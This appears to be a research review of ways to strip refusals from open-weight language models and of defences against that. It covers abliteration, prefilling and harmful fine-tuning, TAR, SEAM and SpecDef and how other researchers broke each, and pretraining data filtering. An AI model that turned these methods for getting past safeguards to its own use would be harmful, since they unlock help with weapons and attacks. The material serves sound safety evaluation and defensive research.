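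The report shows that the models complied, but not whether their technical answers were correct. Llama 3.3 was also a fairly easy target, since Dombrowski and colleagues had found that the unaltered model complied with dangerous requests much more often than other Llama 3 models. Google did not dispute the method and told the newspaper that abliteration was "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

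The program's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, said he had removed the refusals from Google's newer Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. By his count, people had used the program to make more than 3,500 altered models, which others had downloaded 13 million times. One person may download many files, so the total doesn't show how many people use the models.

Most users of altered models don't need the program, because they can download a model that somebody else has already changed. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), carried by Michigan Public, reported that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, listed over 6,000 abliterated models at the end of May, compared with about 600 in 2024. According to researchers at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, these outnumbered models altered by other methods. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting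 a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), published by the news site Transformer, reported more than 6,500 in July, but that total also included models with labels such as "uncensored", so it can't be used to measure growth since May. Many of the models may be versions of the same few originals.

Alice's chief executive, Noam Schwartz, told NPR that a job that once needed a senior data scientist was now possible on a $400 laptop. A laptop at that price can run only fairly small models, which know less, but the altered models on Hugging Face also include some of the most capable ones. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) examined an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI that can turn a software flaw into a working attack without human help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent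 of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, and reported that the same techniques failed against safeguarded versions of Anthropic's models.

Stokel-Walker reported that in the researchers' other tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on known browser flaws in 12 percent of attempts. In a separate test, after the researchers removed its restrictions, it complied with every harmful request. By November, Hugging Face offered several altered versions of GLM-5.3. It had taken down one that its maker advertised for offensive cyber operations, but another from the same maker was still available. The maker claimed that this version refused only 7.5 percent of harmful requests.

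Other tests suggest that these models are not unusually weak. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'* (2026) reported that researchers had defeated the safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tried. In July the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* judged that people could probably remove the safeguards from any open-weight model, which would make a dangerous release irreversible. It also reported that almost a third of answers from the AI models it covered gave meaningful help with preparing terrorist acts, despite their safeguards. For some requests, removing the safeguards therefore makes less difference than it would if they always worked.

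Little is known about what people do with altered models, because the models run on users' own computers, where the developer can't see the requests. Michigan Public reported that some people on X said they used them to make pornography, and that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack. It also reported that someone on a crime forum recommended Weidmann's program to a user who wanted help with scam calls. Samuel Hunter, who studies terrorism at the Nebraska centre, was more worried about encouragement from some altered models than about the information they provide. He described cheerful replies praising a plan to build a bomb, and feared their effect on someone with no other social connections.

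People also have good reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. Schwartz mentioned cybersecurity research and catching criminals, and Hunter said that police might simulate terrorist attacks. Weidmann compared AI models to search engines and objected to a few companies deciding what everyone may ask. Andy Arditi, whose research helped make abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn." In 2024 he and his colleagues had argued that their method did not substantially change the risk of releasing weights, since fine-tuning could already remove refusals. Skilled people could indeed do that, but the method has since made removal easy for many people who would never have fine-tuned a model.

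## Training meant to make a model resist tampering

Ordinary refusal training shapes how a model answers at release, but doesn't account for later changes to the weights. Researchers have tried adding further training, before the developer publishes the weights, so that fine-tuning the refusals away would take far longer than usual or ruin the model.

TAR, SEAM and SpecDef are training methods meant to make a model resist tampering. All three did well in their inventors' tests, but other researchers have since bypassed TAR and SEAM, and SpecDef's inventors proved that a knowledgeable attacker can undo it with moderate resources. These methods may still give some protection against accidents and weak attacks.

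### Training against simulated attacks

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduces Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a method in which the developer attacks the model during training and adjusts it until the attacks stop working.

The developer first applies an ordinary safeguard, such as training that scrambles the model's internal activations on weapons-related biology. The developer then fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful material for 64 steps, as an attacker might, and measures how much forbidden knowledge the copy regains. Next, the developer changes the original weights so that a copy under the same attack would regain less of it. Tamirisa and colleagues repeated this 750 times, using several kinds of attack.

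In symbols, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ₁ × average of *L*_TR(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × *L*_retain(θ).

attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and the average is over the different attacks. *L*_TR, the tamper-resistance loss, is high if the attacked model has recovered what it was supposed to have lost. *L*_retain is high if the unattacked model has become worse at harmless text. *L*_retain combines the usual next-word error with a penalty for activations that differ from their earlier values. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between resisting attacks and staying useful.

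As an approximation, TAR works out the correction for the attacked copy and applies it directly to the original. An exact calculation would be impractical because it would have to trace how each original weight affects all 64 steps of the attack.

The results depended heavily on the choice of *L*_TR. When the researchers made the obvious choice, which was to maximize the attacker's training error, the error rose sharply during the first few steps of an attack and then fell again, so an attacker only had to keep going. They got better results by rewarding the model for spreading its probability evenly over many possible next words after an attack. This eventually stopped the simulated attacker at every step.

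TAR was tested on Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, using WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Guessing gets 25 percent right. The original model scored 70.5 percent on the biology questions. With TAR, it scored 28.1 percent before any attack and an average of 35.2 percent after 26 different fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. With RMU, an earlier method of removing knowledge, the score rose from 31.2 percent to 64.9 percent.

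The training that produced this resistance also lowered the model's accuracy on other subjects from 67.3 to 54.7 percent. The benefit was much smaller for refusals. After fine-tuning, harmful requests succeeded 63.9 percent of the time with TAR and 72.5 percent with ordinary refusal training. The model's conversation score also fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that TAR was less reliable against attacks that trained small add-ons to the model, and against some learning rates not used in TAR's own training. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Their main figures are averages over many attacks, whereas a real attacker would keep whichever attack worked best.

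### Re-running the tests

An early version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. Xiangyu Qi, who had led the 2023 experiments on removing refusals, and colleagues from Princeton and Google checked this claim in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025). They also re-tested RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's activations on harmful questions towards random noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused over 90 percent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

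For RepNoise, the team used the developers' own model, code, data and settings, except that they shuffled the training examples into a random order. They ran each attack five times. At two of the learning rates, the most successful run made the model almost as harmful as one with no defence. Without the shuffling, they reproduced the published result, which the developers had measured on a single ordering of the data.

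TAR had the same weakness. Repeating the original attacks with different random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random choices) sometimes broke it. In *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a master's-level study at MIT, Zhang (2025) also found that the same attack could succeed from one random start and fail from another. Qi and colleagues also got very different results after slightly changing the training settings, the software that ran the training, or the standard wording around the test questions.

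This randomness helps the attacker, who can try again and needs to succeed only once. If an attack works one time in five, ten independent attempts have about an 89 percent chance of at least one success. A defence that usually holds may be enough to keep users from removing the refusals by accident, but it is not enough to stop someone who is trying to remove them.

Qi and colleagues suggested that developers make narrower claims about tamper resistance, like those made for burglar-resistant safes. A safe rated TL-15 has withstood 15 minutes of attack by an expert using a limited set of common tools. The rating covers only those tools and that length of attack, so a buyer knows what it means.

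### Making harmful training backfire

SEAM, a method from *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025), lets harmful fine-tuning change the model but is designed so that the changes destroy the model's other abilities.

Fine-tuning relies on gradients. A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the model's error fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. Let *g*ₐ be the gradient for harmful examples and *g*_b the gradient for harmless ones. If an attacker takes a small step of size η against *g*ₐ, the error on harmless text changes by about

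−η × |*g*ₐ| × |*g*_b| × cos φ,

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. When they point in similar directions, the cosine is positive, and training on harmful examples also improves the model's harmless answers. When they point in opposite directions, the cosine is −1, and every step towards better harmful answers makes the model worse at everything else.

SEAM trains the model to bring about the second situation. It minimises

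*L*_ul + α*L*_up + β cos(*g*ₐ, *g*_b).

The last term increases the angle between the gradients. The first, *L*_ul, makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers, so that an attacker needs more training steps and damages the model more in the process. The middle term, *L*_up, trains the model to refuse harmful requests, which also helps keep the rest of it stable. The numbers α and β set the balance between the terms. Calculating exactly how each weight affects the angle would be far too slow for a large model, so SEAM estimates the effect by shifting the weights slightly and measuring how the gradients change.

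SEAM barely affected ordinary use of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2. The model's average score on four general tests fell from 51.6 to 50.8 percent, and people could still fine-tune it for harmless tasks about as well as before. The researchers then attacked the model by fine-tuning it on 1,000 harmful examples. After the weaker attacks, it still mostly refused harmful requests. The strongest attack lowered its general score below 30 percent, close to guessing on some tests, and its answers to harmful requests no longer contained useful information.

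Their result was less clear when they trained SEAM on some kinds of harm and attacked it with others. The gentlest attack raised the model's harmfulness score to 11.7 percent, while its general score stayed at 49.7 percent. Elsewhere in the paper, they count a model as compromised if its harmfulness score exceeds 10 percent and its general score exceeds 30 percent. The attack narrowly succeeded by that standard, although it raised an undefended model's harmfulness score to 27.1 percent.

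The term "self-destructive" also overstates the deterrent, because an attacker who ruins one copy still has the original file and can start again with different settings. SEAM therefore protects a model only if no practical attack leaves it both harmful and capable. Wang and colleagues tested several attacks designed to evade the defence, but left for later research attacks that train the model for a specific harmful task while preserving its abilities.

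### Nine attacks on 21 models

These defences are hard to compare from their inventors' papers because each team chose its own attacks and tests. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the same nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, including models with only basic training, ordinary chat models, and five versions of Llama 3 with added defences. Two of the attacks fine-tuned models on harmless data to imitate accidental damage. For each model and attack, a program tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result.

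Another AI model scored the answers from 0 to 1 for whether they complied with harmful requests and how specific and convincing they were. An attack counted only if it reduced the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10 percent. This cap was needed because a badly damaged model may comply with every request but give useless answers. Without the cap, the most harmful version of Alibaba's Qwen3 8B scored 18 percent on MMLU-Pro, down from 59 percent.

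At least one attack raised each model's harmfulness above 0.74 within the cap. Ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. Larger models were no more resistant in a smaller set of tests, where the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 reached 0.93.

Llama 3 with TAR had a worst score 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, the largest improvement among the five defended versions. But even before an attack, it scored only about 18 percent on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45 percent for ordinary Llama 3. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, though some came from failing to give answers in the requested format.

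Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences, including TAR, to three models. None withstood every attack while keeping the model useful. TAR lowered the average harmfulness after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Two other defences cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to below 10 percent, but attackers could still make those models highly harmful. SEAM was not among the seven, but a related method that tries to make harmful fine-tuning degrade a model had almost no effect on two of the three models.

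These results are strong evidence against this whole group of defences, because the researchers searched for good attack settings instead of relying on a few fixed ones. However, they mostly used the defences' default settings, and better tuning might make the defences slightly stronger. They also studied only defences that try to preserve refusals, so their results don't apply to models that never learned the dangerous material.

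### Attacks that need no training

TAR and SEAM prepare a model for an attacker who trains it, but a model that already has the knowledge to answer a harmful request needs no further training to do so. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested both defences against abliteration, which blocks the direction in a model's activations that produces refusals, and prefilling, which supplies the first words of a compliant answer.

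Abliteration was much more effective than the other attack. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, it raised the success rate against an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model defended with TAR from 4 to 62 percent. Against the same model with SEAM, it raised the rate from 0 to 96 percent, almost the same as the 97 percent it achieved against the model with neither defence.

SEAM's trap has no effect here because it depends on an attacker following the harmful gradient, and abliteration doesn't use gradients. TAR did better, perhaps partly because its model was less capable overall. It scored 47 percent on MMLU, an easier version of MMLU-Pro, compared with 63 percent for SEAM and 68 percent for the original model.

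The success rates somewhat favor the attacker, because Kuo and colleagues tried 96 versions of the attack and counted a request as answered if any of them worked. With a single version chosen in advance, they got 84 percent against SEAM but only 30 percent against TAR. Their figures for TAR are also not fully consistent. The full attack's success rate on AdvBench is 68 percent in another table, and the two tables differ much more on a second set of requests. The result for SEAM is therefore firmer than the one for TAR.

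In the same study, Kuo and colleagues independently tested SEAM against fine-tuning, the attack it was designed to resist. Harmful requests succeeded 73 percent of the time with SEAM, compared with 77 percent for the undefended model and 50 percent with TAR. Kuo and colleagues trained their own versions of both defences on different data from SEAM's original, so this does not disprove the earlier SEAM results, but it suggests that those results depend heavily on the set-up.

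*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper for a 2026 machine learning conference, similarly argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is an incomplete standard, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or activations with fewer resources than fine-tuning requires.

A developer can add abliteration to the attacks used in training. Kuo and colleagues did this with a method called ART, which lowered abliteration's success rate on the Llama model from 99 to 65 percent but gave no protection against fine-tuning. Combining ART with TAR lowered the success rates to 67 percent for abliteration and 43 percent for fine-tuning. On a smaller model, ART also increased refusals of harmless requests from 0 to 11 percent. The researchers concluded that robust protection would have to remove the harmful knowledge, because a model that still has it remains open to attacks its developer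 did not anticipate.

### Making the weights hard to train

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents SpecDef, short for Spectral Deformation, which is designed to make all further training fail, whatever the data. It needs no examples of harmful behaviour.

The method relies on how curvature affects training. If the model's error is the height of a landscape and each position is one setting of the weights, training takes steps downhill. Curvature measures how quickly the slope changes, so it is high in a narrow ravine and low in a broad valley. In a narrow ravine, a step of ordinary length lands high on the opposite side.

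A model with a single weight *x* and error ½*Lx*², where *L* is the curvature, shows the effect. The slope is *Lx*, so a step with learning rate η changes *x* to (1 − η*L*)*x*. If η is less than 2/*L*, repeated steps bring *x* closer to zero, where the error is smallest. If η is greater than 2/*L*, each step overshoots by more than the last, and training diverges. Raising the curvature from 1 to 1,000,000 therefore lowers the limit on the learning rate from 2 to 0.000002.

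A real model has many weights and therefore many directions, some much steeper than others. A learning rate small enough for the steepest direction makes hardly any progress in the rest. Rosati and colleagues use a standard result for the fastest possible method that relies only on slopes, applied to a smooth, bowl-shaped landscape. The number of steps it is guaranteed to need is about

√(2*Ld*²/ε) − 1,

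where *d* is the distance to the best weights and ε is the error one is willing to accept. Multiplying the curvature by a million therefore multiplies the number of steps by about a thousand. In practice, many language models stop learning altogether at rates below about one millionth, because the changes become too small to have an effect. If the curvature is high enough, no usable learning rate remains.

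SpecDef raises the curvature by changing how the model's layers stretch their inputs. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights called a matrix, and the matrix's largest singular value is the most it can stretch any input. Rosati and colleagues proved that, for common types of model, the curvature has a lower bound that grows with the largest singular value of a chosen weight matrix.

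Enlarging the weights alone would ruin the model's answers, so SpecDef also adds a layer that cancels the change. Suppose a layer has a single weight of 1. SpecDef would replace it with two layers whose weights are 10,000 and 0.0001. Their product is still 1, so the model gives the same output. But if fine-tuning adds 0.001 to the second weight, the product rises to 11, whereas the same change to the original weight would have produced 1.001.

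On a real model, the researchers multiplied the 25 largest singular values in each of five layers. Processing ten layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took less than 15 seconds. The change affected the models' test scores by no more than about one percentage point.

SpecDef was first tested on a Llama 3.1 model after another method had removed some of its biology knowledge. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning restored the model's WMDP score to over 60 percent within 20 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With SpecDef set to a multiplier of 10,000, training diverged after about ten steps at every learning rate tested. None of the earlier defences in the comparison survived changes in the learning rate, although a model trained on filtered data lasted longer than TAR.

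The multiplier has to be large enough. On gpt-oss-20b, 1,000 was too small and 10,000 worked, while preventing harmful fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 in every run took one million. A multiplier that is too small can even help an attacker, because steeper slopes speed up training as long as it doesn't diverge. Three newer training methods that take curvature into account did not overcome SpecDef at high multipliers, though one, Muon, lasted longer than the others before diverging.

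SpecDef's main drawback for honest users is that it also blocks useful training. A hospital could run the model but could not fine-tune it to write notes in its own format. A developer who used the current version would therefore give up one of the main reasons to publish weights. Rosati and colleagues hope that later versions can block only certain kinds of training.

### Erased concepts in image models

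Users could delete the safety filter from Stable Diffusion, an image model, so researchers looked for ways to change the model's weights instead. One method, ESD, retrains the model so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, such as nudity or a particular painter's style, but further training can reverse this.

Rosati and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 205 prompts that had always produced nudity with the original model. After ESD, only 32 of the pictures contained nudity. The researchers then trained a small add-on to restore the nudity, and the number rose to about 119.

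IMMA, an earlier defence against this kind of retraining, reduced the number to about 62, and SpecDef reduced it to zero. The researchers counted a collapsed model as a successful defence, though, so the zero doesn't mean the retrained model still made good pictures.

The result was similar for Van Gogh's style. After ESD erased the style, further training brought it back within ten passes through the training pictures, even when IMMA protected the model. With SpecDef, the style had not returned after 50 passes.

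### What it costs to undo SpecDef

In these tests, the attacker trained the model in the usual way. Someone who knows how SpecDef works can look for the added layers and merge them with the layers they cancel. A developer could try to disguise the added layers, but Rosati and colleagues proved that an attacker could still restore normal training another way.

Suppose the model has *n* layers and the largest singular value in any of them is *M*. According to the theorem, an attacker can reduce this value to *M*^(1/*k*) by adding at most (*k* − 1) × *n* layers, without changing the model's output.

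For example, suppose *M* is 1,000,000. If the attacker splits each layer into three, *k* is 3, and the largest singular value falls to the cube root of *M*, which is 100. The three layers together can still stretch an input by a factor of up to 1,000,000, though each stretches it by at most 100. A model with ten layers would need at most 20 more. If all the layers are the same size, the model becomes about three times as large, and each training step takes roughly three times as much computation.

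The developer can respond by using a larger multiplier, but the attacker's model grows much more slowly than the multiplier does. If *M* increases from a million to a trillion, the attacker must split each layer into six instead of three to bring the singular value back to 100, which only doubles the size of the model. In general, the number of layers the attacker adds, and with it the size of the model, grows with the logarithm of the multiplier.

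Experiments matched the theorem. When the researchers had changed only one layer of Llama 3.1, adding one layer was enough to restore training for a multiplier of 100,000, two for a million and three for a billion. The attack took more computing resources when they had changed every layer. On a small model with 360 million weights, undoing a multiplier of 100,000 made the model about four times as large. Undoing ten million made it about ten times as large, and raised the memory needed from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. Many home computers could handle that. With a model of hundreds of billions of weights, a tenfold increase would be a much bigger obstacle, though probably not to a government or a large company.

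The proof assumes that the model's inputs have a limited size, which is true of ordinary text and pictures. It also assumes that the parts of the model other than its weight matrices, such as the functions between layers, can amplify small changes only to a limited degree. The main theorem covers simple networks, and extending it to the kind used for chat models requires further technical conditions. Under these assumptions, Rosati and colleagues also proved that the weight matrices are the only place where a developer can raise the curvature without limit while leaving the model's output unchanged.

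The theorem covers defences that slow training by raising curvature. A developer could, in principle, also slow training by trapping the model at weights where every small change makes things worse for the attacker, or by starting it far from the weights an attacker wants. Rosati and colleagues think neither is promising, because such traps are rare and possible to escape, and a model's original training usually leaves it close to what an attacker needs. They conclude that any method based on lengthening harmful training can be undone in the same way, but they rule out these two alternatives by citing earlier research, not by using the theorem.

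For this reason, the theorem alone does not show what happens to a model that never learned the dangerous knowledge and may have to change more to acquire it. The theorem also does not cover locked hardware or encryption, which Rosati and colleagues recommend exploring. It largely does not apply to SEAM either, because SEAM mainly aims to make harmful training damage the model, not to slow that training down. The evidence against TAR and SEAM comes from experiments.

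### Why step counts mislead

Researchers usually describe tamper resistance as the number of fine-tuning steps a model withstands. Casper and colleagues found that researchers who propose new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, whereas in tests by other researchers, the best defences withstood only several hundred steps.

Developers and critics can disagree about whether a model resists tampering partly because the size of a training step depends on the learning rate. In Rosati and colleagues' comparison, a model with TAR still scored only 31 percent on the WMDP biology questions after 510 steps at the lowest learning rate. At ten times that rate, it passed 60 percent in about 66 steps. It would be true to say both that the model resisted 500 steps and that it failed in fewer than 100.

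Steps also differ in how many examples they use. Wang and colleagues' standard attack on SEAM took 250 steps with four examples each, or 1,000 examples in total. Some of Qi and colleagues' attacks on TAR took 1,000 steps with 64 examples each, or 64,000 in total. Those attacks took four times as many steps as the attack on SEAM but used 64 times as many examples, so comparing only the steps would understate the difference.

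Casper and colleagues note that thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, although they are unsure how hard it would be for an attacker to obtain suitable training data. Step counts are irrelevant to abliteration, which involves no training.

It also matters who tests a defence, because developers tend to test the attacks they had in mind when they designed it. Tamirisa and colleagues made a serious effort to go further, adding new attacks whenever they found one that broke an early version of TAR. But this can fit the defence to a particular list of attacks, and other researchers have more reason to look for attacks missing from that list.

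Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, proposed a measure that takes account of the whole attack instead of only its end. They test a model every 100 steps and multiply its safety score by its capability score. Safety is the share of dangerous biology questions it gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. They then add up the results over the attack:

tamper resistance integral = ∫ safety(*t*) × capability(*t*) d*t*,

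where *t* is the number of steps so far. A model that holds out for 400 steps scores higher than one that fails after 50, even if both end up equally dangerous. Because the two scores are multiplied, a model can't do well by becoming useless.

TAR came last of the eleven models tested, with a score of 0.145. Its capability score averaged only 0.144. Its safety score averaged 0.917, which means it answered about 8 percent of the dangerous questions correctly, far fewer than it would have by guessing. So it was probably failing to give a usable answer much of the time, which made it look safer than a model that had forgotten the biology.

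The new measure also has problems. Microsoft's small Phi-3 model ranked first, with 0.358, despite having no special defence against tampering. The formula does not account for a model's initial knowledge, so a model that never had much knowledge of dangerous biology can score well without resisting tampering. Each test also used only 100 questions. TamperBench is more informative for a developer deciding whether to release a model, because it searches for the most harmful result an attacker could get from a model that still works. Neither measure shows how much money and labour an attack would take, which is what a developer most needs to know.

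### Accidents and unskilled users

A defence that fails against a determined attacker may still help someone who does not want to remove the refusals. Hossain and colleagues tried a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and 2 percent harmful examples. This is closer to what might happen if a company fine-tuned a model on data it had not checked carefully.

Some defences worked fairly well here after the researchers tuned their settings. A method called Booster reduced harmfulness on Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but on the version of Llama 3 without chat training it reduced harmfulness only from 0.56 to 0.41. A version of TAR reduced harmfulness on the Llama 3 chat model from 0.39 to 0.22. Against the full-strength attack, the same tuned defences were almost useless, with harmfulness of at least 0.82 in every case.

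Another defence, CRL, helped a little when the fine-tuning data was entirely harmless. After fine-tuning, the model's average harmfulness was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for ordinary Llama 3, and it kept its general abilities. A developer could reasonably include a defence like this in a release, as long as nobody treats it as protection against deliberate misuse.

The benefit against unskilled attackers is more doubtful, since they can download a model that someone else has altered. A defence would stop them only if it discouraged nearly everyone who could remove the refusals and would share the result.

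That group is also growing, because AI models can now do much of the engineering. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that tamper resistance mostly raises costs for an attacker who has such help. It describes the barriers as improving but "still frighteningly low".

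## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Data filtering keeps dangerous knowledge out of the training data. Training a model to resist tampering usually leaves that knowledge inside the model, where an attacker may find another way to reach it. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, the first stage, in which they learn to predict ordinary text, so filtering has to start there. A user who wants the missing ability must then teach the model the subject or supply the facts with each question.

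Filtering has withstood much more retraining than refusals have. But someone who already had suitable texts could reverse the filtering in the best-known experiment for less than $100 in computing, and a filtered model can still use facts given in the prompt.

### The *Deep Ignorance* models

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch on the same data, with and without filtering. They wanted the filtering to remove biology that could help someone make a weapon. As a fairly harmless stand-in for this biology, they used the knowledge covered by the biology questions in WMDP, the test TAR's developers had used.

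Their filter had two stages. The first searched every training document for 6,178 technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing. Another AI model had drawn these terms from 15,231 scientific papers on the subject, and a second check had narrowed the list. The filter kept any document with fewer than two of the terms, which was about 92 percent of the total. In the second stage, a small AI classifier scored each of the other documents from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to contain the unwanted knowledge. The researchers set the cut-off at about 0.01, so even a low score was enough to remove a document.

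Searching for words takes little computing, and the classifier had to process only a small share of the documents. Building and running the whole filter took less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train a model.

In a test that included web pages, the word list caught 98 percent of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The classifier was meant to keep some of these harmless documents in the training data.

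Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion included more science and more examples of following instructions. The "strong" filter removed everything the word list flagged, without using the classifier. This was 8.4 percent of the web documents and 9.4 percent of those in the final stage. The "weak" filter did the same for the web documents but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 5 percent. Models with filtered data trained on some of the remaining text twice, so every model trained on the same amount.

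### What the filtered models knew

A model can often answer WMDP's multiple-choice questions correctly without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent. Three larger AI models scored between 50 and 55 percent when given only the answer options.

The researchers therefore made two harder versions of the test. The first left out the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly, leaving 868. For the second, they gave the model each question without its options and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, so it could not compare the answers.

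On the 868 questions, the unfiltered model scored 43 percent, the strongly filtered one 35 percent and the weakly filtered one 34 percent. On the version without options, which was the hardest test to game, they scored 36, 24 and 27 percent respectively. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the filtered models showed almost no knowledge of the subject on that version. On four general tests, the filtered models' average scores were within two points of the unfiltered model's.

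Filtering might also have removed practice at answering multiple-choice questions, which would lower a model's score even if it still had the knowledge being tested. To check this, the researchers trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on nearly 99,000 documents of multiple-choice questions about other subjects. Both models' scores on the 868 questions rose by about two points, so the gap between them remained.

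### Ten thousand steps of retraining

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by fine-tuning them on WMDP's collection of 24,453 relevant papers. Two passes through the collection came to about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this training as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training.

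Filtering also prevented harmless fine-tuning from accidentally removing the safeguard. The filtered models did no better on the biology questions after the researchers fine-tuned them on Wikipedia articles. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activations on a forbidden subject.

Attacks that optimised changes to the model's activations did better, raising scores on the multiple-choice questions but not on the version without options. O'Brien and colleagues suspected that these changes had taught the model tricks for choosing among options. They also pointed out that their attacks show only the least an attacker could achieve, since someone else might find a better one.

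### A filtered model that failed after 126 steps

A result published in 2026 seems to contradict this. Rosati and colleagues compared SpecDef with earlier defences, including the strongly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance*. An attack with a learning rate of 0.00003 raised that model's score on WMDP's biology questions above 60 percent after about 126 steps. At 0.00001, the score had reached only 48 percent when the attack ended after 510 steps.

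O'Brien and colleagues trained the model on scientific papers and then asked it questions about the subject. Rosati and colleagues instead trained it on 1,020 of the test's own questions and kept back 255 others to measure the result. They used six questions per step, so the model had trained on only about 750 questions when its score passed 60 percent.

Training on 750 questions probably did not restore most of what the model had missed in about 43 million deleted documents. The filtered model ended up scoring higher than the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model, which had read those documents but scored only 53 percent on the full set of questions. A likely explanation is that the filtered model learned how WMDP's correct answers tend to look, because Rosati and colleagues' version of the test included the easily guessed questions. The earlier practice on other subjects would not have taught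 it this. Some of the gain may also be real knowledge, if the training questions and the held-back ones covered the same facts.

The studies therefore don't conflict. O'Brien and colleagues showed that training a filtered model on the literature restores the missing knowledge slowly, while Rosati and colleagues showed that a filtered model can quickly learn to pass a particular test. Repeating the second study's attack on the unfiltered model, with the guessable questions removed, would show how much of the gain was knowledge. The second study still favours filtering over most alternatives, because at the same learning rate the earlier methods that tried to remove knowledge after training withstood the attack for only 20 to 66 steps.

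### What it costs to put the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that ten thousand steps is "not a very large amount". Anyone able to run 100 steps already has the computers, code and skill to run thousands more. Their four fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two high-end GPUs. From this, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimated that a single run would cost about $50.

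O'Brien and colleagues expected the data to be a bigger obstacle than the computing. WMDP's creators had spent over $200,000 on its questions and datasets, and truly dangerous material may be harder to collect than a harmless stand-in. But the texts used in the attack were published papers, and much of WMDP's budget paid experts to write and check questions, which an attacker doesn't need. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that nobody understands well how the effort put into a dataset affects an attack's success.

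Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, studied a case where the missing data is easy to get. Protein language models learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins, much as chat models learn from words. They help scientists predict how a change to a protein will affect it. Because they might also help someone design a dangerous virus, the developers of two prominent models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left many viral sequences out of the training data.

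The researchers trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering out the viral proteins made the models worse at predicting them and had almost no effect on how well the models predicted other proteins. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on viral proteins grew with size, because the unfiltered models improved faster as they got larger.

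The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the sequences they had removed. Recovering the lost ability took the most computation for the largest model, at 14 to 24 billion billion calculations. At the speed the researchers assumed, that is 12 to 20 hours on one NVIDIA H100 chip, or $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. The retrained models became slightly worse at predicting other proteins, but the loss was less than a tenth of the gain on viral ones.

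Researchers had expected specialised models to be easier to alter because they are small, so we can't infer from this result how much effort it would take to alter the largest chat models. It does show that filtering offers little protection when anyone can download the missing data in a convenient form.

### Supplying the facts in the prompt

A user may be able to supply the missing knowledge in the prompt instead of retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues had another AI model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from summaries of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert to answer from memory but easy with the summary in front of them. The filtered models did well when the researchers put the summary in the prompt.

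Circuit breaking worked better here because it interferes with how a model processes the subject, wherever the facts come from. Models with both defences often failed to find the answer even when it was in the prompt. But when the researchers fine-tuned a model and then gave it the summary, none of the defences they tested worked, alone or together.

O'Brien and colleagues noted that someone who can find the right document for the model could also read it. This is a good reason to doubt that a filtered model adds much danger when one page contains the answer. The argument is weaker for work that requires combining dozens of papers, where a model that reads quickly could save a person months. Their test doesn't cover such work, because each question needed only one summary.

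### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss
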